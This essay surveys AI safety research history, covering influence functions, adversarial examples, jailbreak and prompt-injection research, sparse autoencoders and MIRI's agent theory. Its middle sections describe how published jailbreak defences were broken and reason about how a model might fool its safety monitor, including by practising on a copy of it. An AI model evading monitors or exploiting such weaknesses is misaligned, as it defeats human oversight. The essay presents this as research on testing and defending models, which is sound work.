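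They fine-tuned two models on data that was half harmless and half misaligned, such as examples with mistakes in mathematics or medical advice. They ranked the examples, removed the top ones, retrained, and had a model judge how evil or flattering the retrained model was. Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the trait, and training on those examples alone made it stronger. Concept Influence did best on all four datasets.

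Kowal and colleagues then simplified their method by dropping the curvature and then most of the other terms, until they were only comparing the trait's direction with the model's activity on each example. For 1,000 examples, this simplest version took 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for ordinary influence functions. The simple versions performed comparably in many of the tests, and the team also found them competitive at filtering a dataset that people had written for training chat assistants. In *Steering by Influence* (2026), other researchers instead use influence scores to decide how much each example should count when they build such a direction.

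Half of the data in Kowal and colleagues' main tests were bad. Li and colleagues had success with influence methods at the same proportion, and Paulo and colleagues found that a classifier did well at it. A harder test would hide a few damaging examples among thousands of harmless ones.

### What a developer would do with the scores

Hampel and Cook studied how one observation affects an estimate, which matters when a study has forty patients and one of them is unusual. In a model trained on billions of texts, removing one text changes almost nothing, so even knowing its exact influence would rarely help make the model safer. A developer needs to know which group of texts to remove and how the model will behave afterwards. Researchers can estimate a group's effect by adding up individual influences, but the estimate becomes less reliable as the group grows.

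Basu and colleagues showed that the assumptions behind the original formula fail for neural networks. Bae and colleagues responded by working out what the formula does estimate, which is more useful than defending it or giving it up. Safety work requires only that the formula rank training examples well enough that removing the top ones improves the model, which is a looser standard than accurately estimating either the old target or the new one. Paulo and colleagues confirmed that the ranking can be good enough for fine-tuning on a few thousand examples. For pretraining, the evidence is mixed and extends only to 5.6 billion tokens.

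If attribution worked perfectly, a developer could delete or rewrite the training examples behind a bad trait, or stop buying data from the supplier who provided them. She could also learn whether a worrying reply came from imitating science fiction or from something that removing data would not fix. Few alignment projects lead so directly to an action, but tools that need less compute would often lead her to the same one. A classifier can find bad data that look bad, and a search engine or a comparison of the model's internal activations can find data that resemble the bad answer.

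Attribution has no good substitute when the harmful data look harmless, or when nobody knows what to look for. For example, training on insecure code can make a model malicious in conversation, and neither the wording nor the subject would lead anyone from one to the other. Most experiments so far started with data that the researchers already knew to be bad, so they show that attribution scores carry information about causes, but not that a developer couldn't have found the cause another way.

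Parts of the field still pursue the older question. Ilyas and Engstrom measured success by how well they could predict the effect of leaving out random data, and progress on that measure has been impressive. Better predictions could lead to better safety tools, since anyone choosing which data to delete needs to know what effect deleting it will have. But simple methods have removed bad traits nearly as well as influence functions, so more accurate predictions may not be what developers need.

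Grosse would probably not have chosen influence functions without K-FAC, since few other people could have made the calculation feasible for a model with 52 billion parameters. His group also judged EK-FAC against the PBRF, a target that some of the same people had defined a year earlier. However, they applied EK-FAC to replies about shutdown and superintelligence, which have nothing to do with training networks faster. Later researchers have not been protective of the method either. Kowal and colleagues reported that crude versions of their own technique worked nearly as well and ran 20 times faster, a result that a group defending a favourite method would have had little reason to look for.

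## From adversarial examples to jailbreak research

Researchers who use influence functions look for the cause of bad behaviour in the training data, while those who study adversarial robustness look for inputs that trigger it once the model is in use. Work on adversarial robustness started with image classifiers in 2013. From 2023, several of the best-known researchers in the field, including Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and Zico Kolter, turned to language models. They kept their strict rule about how to test a defence, but had to give up the precise limit on the attacker and the automatic check for failure that had made their old problem manageable.

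### Pictures that fool a classifier

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make a network misclassify a picture by changing it so slightly that a person would hardly notice. They found the change by searching for whatever most increased the network's error, and the same change could fool a second network trained on different pictures. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the paper, later co-led OpenAI's superalignment team. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers, Carlini showed a picture of a tabby cat that a classifier labeled correctly with 88% confidence. After a change that nobody in the audience could see, the classifier was 99% confident that the picture showed guacamole.

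Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained this with the simplest kind of classifier, a linear one. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. An attacker who may change each input by at most ε does the most damage by moving every input in whichever direction its weight makes harmful. The score then shifts by

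$$\epsilon \times m \times n$$

where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of inputs. With 1,000 weights of size 0.1 and a change of 0.01 per input, the score shifts by 1. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is two or three of the 255 steps in which an ordinary image file stores it. Suppose the classifier answers "cat" whenever the score is above 0, and a photograph scores 0.8. The attacker can bring it down to −0.2, and the answer changes.

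The same tiny changes made at random would mostly cancel out, and the score would typically move by only about 0.03. So a developer who tests her classifier on slightly noisy pictures will probably see nothing wrong. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave in much the same way because designers prefer nearly linear components, which are easier to train. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images of handwritten digits. Adding such images to its training lowered the error rate to 17.9%, while adding random noise instead left it between 86% and 90%.

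### Training for the worst case

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the examples as they are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed lowering the loss on the worst version of each example that an attacker could produce:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

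Here θ is the network's parameters, x a picture, y its correct label, L the loss and S the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner part is an attack, which searches for the change δ that raises the loss most. The outer part is training, which adjusts θ to minimize the loss under that attack. Suppose network A has a loss of 0.1 on a picture and 4 on its worst permitted version, while network B has losses of 0.3 and 0.9. Robust training favors B because its worst-case loss is lower, even though ordinary training would favor A.

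For colour photographs, S commonly contains every change of at most 8 of the 255 steps per pixel. Mądry and colleagues' best network for handwritten digits was right more than 89% of the time against the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, their best network was right 46% of the time, compared with about 95% for an ordinary network on unaltered pictures. They still concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach", and they published the digit and photograph models so that others could attack them.

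Their formula appealed to researchers because a low worst-case loss protects against every change in S, including those that nobody has thought of yet. In practice, though, they could only search for the worst change and hope that they had found it. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Kolter removed that doubt for a slightly different S. Their program classifies many copies of a picture, each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer comes up with probability p, then no change of total size below

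$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64, which covers a change of 0.0064 to each of 10,000 pixels. Nobody needs to test this against attackers, because it is a theorem. But it depends entirely on having a formula for the size of a change.

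### Who would attack this way

By 2018 that small change had become the standard threat model. A threat model states who might cause harm, what they can do and what counts as failure. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found well over fifty papers that assumed an attacker who receives a randomly chosen picture and may alter it only slightly. Many of the papers presented their defences as contributions to security, so Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers had to make changes too small for people to notice. They found no compelling example.

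The most common illustration of an adversarial example was a stop sign subtly altered to make a self-driving car misread it. A real vandal could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes less skill and works every time. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because some blow over in the wind. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match wants to get past an automatic copyright filter, but he can crop the video or add a thick border because the viewers won't mind. A spammer doesn't alter a randomly chosen message, because he can write whatever he likes.

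The standard measure was also a poor guide to what people notice. Hardly anyone will notice if a photograph moves sideways by one pixel, but the shift changes most of the pixel values a lot, so the standard rules usually exclude it.

The field drifted from its original question. Szegedy and colleagues had found something surprising about neural networks, and small pixel changes were a good way to study it. These changes were also easy to define and gave every paper a number to improve, and people soon began describing improvements in that number as security. The criticism came partly from a founder of the field, Ian Goodfellow, who was one of Gilmer's co-authors. Gilmer and colleagues accepted that there could be good scientific reasons to study tiny changes, and asked researchers to state theirs.

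The old rules can reasonably be defended. An attacker who can make any change can also make a small one, so a classifier that fails against small changes will also fail against a realistic attacker. Passing the test was therefore necessary for security but far from sufficient. Raising the score on CIFAR-10 from 46% to 50% was a scientific advance, but it would have been hard to identify anyone it made safer.

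### Defences that their authors had tested badly

The field's other problem was that most defences failed even under its own narrow rules. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference. Seven of them hid the gradient, which tells an attacker how to change the picture, but left the classifier's mistakes in place. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the limits that each defence's paper had set for attackers. Mądry and colleagues' robust training held up, with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences that Carlini and his co-authors had by then shown to be weaker than reported.

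These papers were peer-reviewed, and their authors had attacked their own systems. But a single successful attack is enough to refute the claim that a defence works, and people who have just built a defence tend to stop looking for one too soon. Computer security has an old rule, which the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883, that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the system works. In machine learning, this means that whoever tests a defence must study it first and design an attack for it, called an adaptive attack. Carlini, Goodfellow, Mądry and others turned the rule into a guide, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019).

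Some of the checks are simple. An attacker with full knowledge of a network should never do worse than one who can only see its answers, so if a paper reports otherwise, the test is faulty. Years after the guide appeared, Carlini examined a defence published at a top security conference. The paper's own test attack had made the classifier more accurate. He changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell from 92% to 5%.

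Carlini also showed his audience the best results, because critics had accused him of choosing weak papers. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 had risen steadily until about 2020, then nearly stopped improving. At the earlier rate, it would have reached about 90% by the time of his talk. He estimated that researchers had written more than 9,000 papers on the problem in ten years.

### The move to language models

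In June 2023, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, including Tramèr of ETH Zurich, asked in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* whether a language model's safety training would hold against inputs designed to defeat it. The standard automatic methods for attacking text succeeded in at most 8% of trials against a safety-trained chatbot. The researchers then tested these methods on cases where they had already established that a harmful input existed. The methods still failed to find it, so their low success rate against the chatbot was no evidence that it was safe.

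They also described their threat models explicitly. A malicious user may want something that the developer has forbidden, or an honest user may ask an assistant to read an email in which a third party has planted instructions (a prompt injection). Carlini and colleagues were less interested in these attacks than in how badly a model could behave in the worst case, as an engineer might study the worst situation a self-driving car could face without believing that anyone wants it to crash.

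A month later Andy Zou, Kolter and others showed that automatic search could defeat the safety training of several leading language models. Dawn Song, who has worked on physical adversarial examples, similarly argued in *Challenges for AI Safety in Adversarial Settings* that discussions of alignment should consider how such attacks affect safety-trained models.

Carlini's stated reasons for the move were partly about alignment. In the slides for a talk, *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?*, Carlini (2023) answered the question "Why do we care?" with the public statement that puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But when he left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in 2025, he said he was going "to continue my research on adversarial machine learning". In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) explained that he had also considered founding a security non-profit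 and becoming a professor, but chose a company that trains large models because he could influence their design before release. He did not expect full artificial general intelligence within two or three years, though he was very unsure.

So he took his old question to the systems where the answer now mattered most. He probably would not have chosen jailbreaks without his background in attacks, but he does not seem to have been protecting his field. He told the alignment researchers that he was the ghost of Christmas yet to come, and that if they repeated his field's mistakes they would have nothing to show for ten years of work.

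### What they could not bring with them

Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr (2025) set out the difficulties more fully in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. The paper appeared at a 2026 conference under a blunter title, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

| | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as failure | A wrong label | A "harmful" answer, which nobody has formally defined |
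| What the attacker may change | Each pixel, by a small fixed amount | Any text, and in some studies the model itself |
| Finding the worst case | Automatic search is fast and reliable | Skilled people still do better than automatic search |
| Checking for failure | Compare two labels | Ask a person or another model |
| The system under test | Usually a fixed, public network | Often a private product that changes without notice |

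Rando and colleagues explain why researchers can't simply define a small change to a sentence and continue as before. With pictures, the right answer depends on the input. If an attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, the classifier should change its answer, and the swap doesn't count as an attack. The researchers therefore needed a limit on changes that would keep the cat a cat. With jailbreaks, the developer wants the model never to give certain answers, whatever anyone types. Any text that gets such an answer counts as an attack, however long or strange it is, so there is no natural limit. Without one, nobody can write down S, which Mądry's formula and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's theorem both need.

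Some attacks are so trivial that they shouldn't count, such as asking a model to repeat harmful text the user supplied. But researchers haven't agreed on a general rule for excluding them.

Checking whether a model has failed is just as difficult. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues searched for words from a list of toxic terms. A computer can do this perfectly, but it has little to do with whether an answer is dangerous. Most researchers now ask another language model to judge. These judges have often counted any answer that was not a refusal as a successful attack, even if it was harmless. They can also be fooled. If a defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, it can score almost perfectly because both models make the same mistakes. People are not always better judges, because someone without the relevant training can't tell whether instructions for a weapon would work.

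Developers could make a model safe by having it refuse everything, so researchers must also measure whether it is still useful. For an image classifier, they would check accuracy on unaltered images, but a general assistant has no single task to test.

Carlini thought language models might turn out to be easier to defend than image classifiers, because text offers far fewer choices than pictures do, perhaps a thousand words from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens instead of a million continuously varying numbers. But he worried that nobody would know. He said he could tell within two days whether a defence for an image classifier worked, and he didn't think anyone in the world could do that for a language model.

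### Twelve defences in 2025

The rule about adaptive testing applies to language models, but researchers largely stopped following it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, covering a range of techniques. The team included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and it ran an online contest with over 500 participants. None of the twelve defences was robust. Most failed in more than 90% of attempts, although the original papers had reported failure rates near zero for the majority. One of the twelve, Circuit Breakers, came from a team that included Kolter.

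The teams that developed the defences had usually tested them on a fixed list of old attacks, or with general-purpose methods and a small computing budget. Blocking 500 known prompts is weak evidence that a defence will block a new one, particularly if its designers used similar prompts to build it. Nasr and colleagues consider such testing worse than the testing their field did with images ten years earlier.

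They deliberately made the study hard on the defences, assuming an attacker with plenty of computing power and testing each defence separately with whichever attack seemed most likely to work. They tested whether a defence could be beaten, not how difficult that would be, and warned readers not to rank the twelve defences by their numbers. Comparing results from different papers is harder still. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of how researchers report success rates, cites earlier work arguing that such rates are not comparable without a shared threat model.

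A company also cares about cost. It can combine several imperfect defences and close the accounts of people who keep trying, and Rando and colleagues accept that layered systems have clearly protected users. They object that companies keep the details secret, so outsiders can't test the systems properly, and that security by secrecy has failed before. They also see hardly any progress in the worst case, although newer models resist the average attempt better.

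Few alignment results lead to such direct advice for developers. They should ignore a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed list of prompts, pay skilled people to attack the whole system before release, and restrict access if those attacks succeed. This advice came directly from earlier research on adversarial examples and requires no new theory.

### Whether to define another small problem

Rando and colleagues offer less help on what researchers should do next. They recognise two good reasons to study attacks: to expose real vulnerabilities and to advance scientific understanding. For the first, they think it is enough to show that harm is possible, even if nobody can measure it exactly. For the second, they want narrow, formally defined problems. They mention that researchers could study jailbreaks in which the attacker may only add a fixed number of words or make limited edits to a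 sentence.

That is close to the game that Gilmer and colleagues criticised. The two papers are compatible if everyone working on the narrow problem presents it as science and not protection. Researchers on image classifiers often failed to do so, perhaps because a paper about security attracts more interest than one about a curious property of networks. Rando and colleagues fairly discuss the opposing view, that the move to language models was an improvement because the field finally took on real attackers. On that view, the unsolved problems show that the field is being honest, and artificially limiting the problem again would be a step backwards.

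I would put more weight on their argument about which problem to solve first. If researchers can't make a classifier withstand changes they can define exactly, they are unlikely to make a chatbot withstand everything. But that doesn't mean solving the classifier problem would help with the chatbot, and ten years of research on pixel changes produced no defence that carried over.

### Misuse and a model's own goals

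One objection to jailbreak research is that it protects the public from criminals, which is worthwhile, but does not address the central problem of alignment. A jailbreak requires a person who wants the forbidden answer, whereas a model with bad goals could cause harm without one, and training it to refuse every dangerous request would not change those goals. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, an essay on what attacks mean for alignment, accepts much of this objection. It grants that a system with good goals that outsiders can exploit "would not necessarily pose a danger".

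The essay replies that most plans for aligning a powerful system use helper models to train or monitor it, and the system may learn to fool them. RLHF has this problem even when nobody is malicious, because training tends to find weaknesses in the reward model much as an attacker finds them in an image classifier. A monitor that a clever input can fool is therefore poor protection against both a criminal and a model with its own goals. Bengio's guardrail has to withstand the same kind of search for weaknesses.

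The essay gives subjective risk ratings to several alignment methods, based on how easily the main system could exploit its helper and how much it would gain by doing so. It rates RLHF and debate as high risk because the system is rewarded for fooling the helper. Imitation learning is rated as less risky because the system gains little from deceiving anyone. Tools that only inspect a finished model are also rated as fairly low risk, although using them to decide when to stop a training run brings back some of the pressure to fool them.

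Developers also cannot assume that more capable helpers will be harder to fool. The essay describes a program that learned to beat KataGo, a Go system stronger than any human player. The program won 97% of its games, although its developers used less than 14% of the computing power that went into training KataGo. This is worrying because Go programs are built to resist opponents, though a more general system might be less brittle.

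Carlini defends attack research more broadly, arguing that if someone trying to make a model deceive its users can't do it, the model won't do so by chance either. This holds only if the tester searches at least as well as whatever might produce the deception. A capable model that looks for its monitor's weaknesses isn't acting by chance, and it may search better than the testers did.

He also advised alignment researchers to choose problems that do not require solving adversarial examples. The essay similarly favors alignment methods that still work when the helpers have weaknesses, because thousands of people have already worked on removing those weaknesses and have made modest progress.

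A robustness researcher who wants to study risks from a model's own goals could attack monitors instead of chatbots, but she would need a different threat model. Someone trying to jailbreak a public chatbot can usually try again. If a filter misses one attempt in 1,000 and the attempts are independent, 1,000 tries give a 63% chance of at least one success. If a developer shuts a model down the first time a monitor with the same miss rate catches it, the model has about a 0.1% chance of success, unless it can practise on a copy of the monitor first.

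## New research agendas that rediscovered older methods

Carlini warned alignment researchers against repeating his field's mistakes, but researchers who start from the safety problem may never have heard of those mistakes. They may also spend years on an idea that another field has already tried. Two research programmes have run long enough for us to judge how serious these risks are. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network through its internal parts, and much of it developed outside the academic study of language models. MIRI tried to build a theory of ideal agents from first principles.

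### Two communities studying the same models

Around 2016, academic language researchers began to examine what neural networks learn about grammar. They trained small classifiers, called probes, on a network's activations (the numbers its internal units produce). Each probe tries to predict a property, such as whether a noun is plural. The researchers also traced sentiment and syntax to individual neurons and studied attention heads, the components that let a model use information from earlier words. They held their first workshop on the subject in 2018, and by 2020 the main computational linguistics conference had a separate track for it.

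In 2020 Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), he wanted to distinguish his work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected an image classifier's decision. Other researchers had begun to doubt those maps. Olah instead tried to work out what individual neurons and the connections between them compute, which was new in computer vision.

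His group moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021. Many newcomers followed, often because they feared such models could threaten humanity. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who had both worked on the academic side, found that the newcomers differed from academics mostly in culture and little in their methods. Until mid-2023 the newcomers shared most of their results on blogs, forums and chat servers, and some argued against formal publication because it might speed up dangerous AI. Many academics didn't know the newcomers existed. The reading lists in popular tutorials for newcomers often started with work from 2021 or 2022.

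When the newcomers started publishing at conferences, academics complained on social media. Yonatan Belinkov, who had helped found the 2018 workshop, wrote that one paper ignored about five years of research, including direct precedents. A popular guide by Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, also credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, but two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. In this technique, researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another and see whether the answer changes. The guide classed the technique as mechanistic, but not the 2022 paper that used it.

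The newcomers also made new discoveries. Academics had already described single attention heads with predictable behavior, but the newcomers explained how pairs of heads work together. For example, given the text "ABABA", a language model can predict "B" because one head looks for earlier cases of "A" and another attends to whatever came next. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that this explanation excited the academic community.

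### Casper's list of renamed ideas

In *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, Stephen Casper (2023), himself a member of the safety community, listed ideas that he thought safety researchers had renamed, reframed or reinvented. He was then a doctoral student at MIT, working with Dylan Hadfield-Menell (Filan, 2023). The post was the fifth of twelve in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, which urged interpretability researchers to build tools that help with real problems.

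| Work by safety researchers | Older work that Casper compared it with |
|---|---|
| Explaining a network as a set of "circuits" | Program synthesis, in which software writes a program to match given behaviour |
| Searching for the small part of a network that performs a task | Network compression |
| Polysemanticity and superposition, in which one neuron responds to several unrelated things | Entanglement, a term in use since 2012 |
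| Detecting deceptive models | Detecting trojans, another word for planted backdoors |
| Contrast-consistent search, a way of finding what a model treats as true | Contrastive probing |

Casper is most convincing about entanglement. Olah's early papers barely discussed the existing research on it, although the team seems to have known about that research. A later paper from the group covered it much better, but by then two sets of researchers were studying the same problem under different names. Casper also said that people in the safety community often told junior researchers not to spend much time reading the literature.

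Calling circuit research a reinvention of program synthesis overstates the similarity, as one commenter pointed out, because nobody had taken a finished method and given it a new name. But the comparison is still a useful warning. There is extensive evidence that program synthesis works on small problems and fails to scale, so people who explain a tiny network by hand should not assume they can do the same for a large one. The comparison with compression gives a more specific warning. In 2020 researchers made a network of random connections perform a task just by deleting the connections that got in the way. So finding a small part of a network that can do a task does not prove that the whole network does it that way.

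Another commenter objected that deception is harder to define than a trojan, because a trojan makes a model behave very differently when some cue appears, while a deceptive model may behave much like an honest one. A third defended reinvention as valuable in itself. It sometimes is, since two groups can approach a problem from different directions and both learn something, but not when researchers in the older field already know why a method misleads people and those in the newer one have to find out again.

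### Sparse dictionaries from 1996 to 2026

One proposed solution to superposition has a thirty-year history. The superposition hypothesis supposes that a network represents more features, or concepts, than it has dimensions. Each feature is a direction in the activations, and only a few are active at once. Dictionary learning tries to recover these directions by writing an activation x as a sum:

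$$\mathbf{x} \approx \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{j} z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

The d's are the learned directions, and each z is the strength of one direction in this activation. To keep most of the z's at zero, the program minimises

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{z}\|_1$$

which adds the error in reproducing x to λ times the sum of the z's.

Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions, as arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another. The three arrows sum to zero, so adding one unit of each changes nothing. An activation made from one unit of feature A and one of feature B therefore also equals two units of A, two of B and one of C. Both descriptions reproduce the activation exactly, but the true one has a penalty of 2λ and the false one a penalty of 5λ, so the program returns the true one.

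Bruno Olshausen and David Field published essentially this objective in 1996 to explain why cells in the first visual area of the cortex respond to short edges at particular angles. They used a program to describe small patches of photographs of natural scenes, each as a sum of a few basic patterns. The program was given no information about the brain, yet the patterns it learned were mostly short edges at various angles.

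Sanjeev Arora and colleagues applied the idea to language in 2016. Language software then represented each word by one list of numbers, or vector, so "tie" had the same vector for the garment and the drawn match. Arora's group showed that such a vector is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for the word's separate senses, and used sparse coding to recover them. They already used the words "polysemous" and "superposition", as Casper pointed out. In 2018 another group trained a sparse autoencoder on word vectors, and Saphra and Wiegreffe list this work among several earlier projects on sparse encoding. In 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues, including Olshausen, applied dictionary learning to the internal activations of a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models.

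Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became popular in 2023 through two papers, one from Anthropic and one led by Hoagy Cunningham. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. Olshausen and Field's program had to search for the best z's for every picture, but an SAE computes them in one quick step, so it suits very large models. Anthropic later extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. Its researchers used a language model to describe features automatically, and they could change Sonnet's behaviour by turning a feature up. When they turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Sonnet described itself as the bridge.

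The objective had been used before, including on language. The scale, the automatic descriptions and the control over a large working model were new. They made the method appealing for safety because an overseer could hope to find a feature for deception and monitor it.

### How the dictionaries compared with simple probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) beat simpler tools on a practical task. They assembled 113 sets of texts, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline had run on the front page. They compared ordinary probes, including logistic regression, which used a model's raw activations, with SAE probes, which used the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

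For each question they chose the method that did best on validation examples, then repeated the choice with SAE probes among the options. An SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 questions, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance on the final test. Next they made the task harder by supplying as few as two training examples, making one answer rare or corrupting the labels. SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement, even though ready-made concepts should help a probe that has little to learn from. SAE probes also generally did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language.

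The features did help explain some of these failures. One probe classified sentences by whether they mentioned a living room, and one of the eight features it relied on responded to objects from scientific experiments. Dropping the less relevant features made that probe slightly better on the unfamiliar texts. But when Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to find misleading patterns in datasets, simple methods gave similar results.

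A probe needs labelled examples of whatever it is meant to detect, and an SAE doesn't. All 113 questions came with labels, so the comparison leaves out the case where nobody knows what to look for, which matters most for finding an unexpected goal in a model. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that SAEs may be useful for other tasks and cite a few successes, such as removing bias from a classifier.

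SAEs also look less able to discover a model's real concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of SAE each accounted for 71% of the variation. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. A rare feature contributes little to the average error, so training does little to make an SAE learn it. This makes SAEs less useful for finding rare behaviour.

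They then trained SAEs on real language models and compared them with versions whose directions or activation patterns they held at or near random values.

| Measure | Full SAE | Crippled version |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well automatic descriptions fit the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

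Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these measures don't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. Academic language researchers had already met this problem. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall work from 2018 and 2019 in which probes without proper controls seemed to extract more from random representations than from trained ones. In 2018 a similar test had also cast doubt on saliency maps, which Olah had wanted to distance his work from. Researchers scrambled a network's parameters and found that some maps hardly changed.

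New designs have not closed the gap. *Shaped SAEs* (October 2026) reports a type of SAE that beat existing ones on a standard benchmark but was only marginally better across Kantamneni's 113 datasets.

Researchers responded quickly to the bad news. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had trained and released a large collection of SAEs, published negative results and gave the work lower priority, according to the titles listed by Arb Research. Two of Kantamneni's co-authors, Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, belonged to that team. By contrast, research on tiny pixel changes continued for years after Gilmer and colleagues questioned its purpose. But SAE research had also started to produce legacy questions, even though the field was only a few years old. Most papers tried to improve measures that are easy to optimise, such as how well an SAE reproduces activations, and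 relatively few tested whether a better score helped anyone control or explain a model.

### MIRI's theory of agents

MIRI, founded in 2000, departed further from existing research. From about 2013 it worked mainly on mathematics, because its researchers thought standard theory could not describe the kind of machine they feared. Textbook decision theory assumes an agent that is separate from its world, knows every logical consequence of its beliefs and never has to reason about a copy of itself.

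One of MIRI's questions was how a machine could trust its own successor. Suppose an agent designs an improved version of itself and will switch it on only after proving that its actions will be safe. The new version also acts on proofs, so the agent must prove that whatever the new version proves is true. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't, in general, prove that its own proofs lead only to true statements. The agent can therefore approve only a successor that uses a weaker system, and the reasoning would get weaker with each generation. Logicians knew the theorem well but had no reason to apply it to machines that rewrite themselves. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in 2013 and offered only partial solutions.

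MIRI's strongest result concerns how confident a reasoner should be about mathematics that it hasn't had time to work out. Philosophers had noticed this problem in the 1960s. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI treated it as a market, in which a ticket for each claim pays $1 if the claim is true. They required prices that no trader with limited computing time could exploit for unlimited profit at limited risk. For example, suppose there are many tickets, each for the claim that a particular distant digit of π is a 7. If they sold for 20 cents each, a trader could keep selling them and make an average of about 10 cents on each, because only about one in ten would pay out. Prices therefore have to settle near 10 cents until someone calculates the digits. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can set such prices, and that it comes to trust its own later judgements in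 roughly the right way. The algorithm is far too slow to use in practice.

MIRI's question about shutdown has probably had more influence than any of its theorems. In 2015 Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues asked what goal would lead an agent to accept being switched off, without trying to get itself switched off, and to build the same willingness into its successors. They showed that their best proposal met only some of these requirements. The next year Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, an established research group, used game theory to answer part of the question with the off-switch game. MIRI then funded Carey's criticism of their approach.

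It is less clear how much MIRI reinvented. The standard theory of causation starts from a list of variables, such as smoking and cancer. In 2021 Garrabrant proposed finite factored sets, a framework for working out which things come first without starting from such a list. A commenter on Casper's post objected that many academics already study causation without predefined variables and that no post about Garrabrant's framework had mentioned their work. The commenter granted that the framework was different, but expected new insights only from people who knew the existing work.

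In 2020 Soares wrote that another MIRI programme, kept mostly secret, had largely failed. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in its January 2024 strategy statement that alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction, and that MIRI would put policy and public communication first and research last. The researchers who worked on the theory of agents left that year. The book that Soares and Yudkowsky published in 2025 is part of this new strategy. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes it as a summary of their terrified view of superintelligence.

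Bourgon blamed a lack of time and did not say that MIRI had asked the wrong questions. No developer is known to have changed a model because of MIRI's theorems. That doesn't show that an established field would have done better, because hardly anyone in the established fields was working on the same questions.

### Who should choose the question

Transformer's essay on insularity describes the drawbacks of isolation in AI safety research. Most non-profit research in the field depends on a small circle of donors. Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. David Krueger, a professor at the Université de Montréal, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in ordinary machine-learning venues. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted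 to talk to, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety calls the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability misguided and attributes it to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

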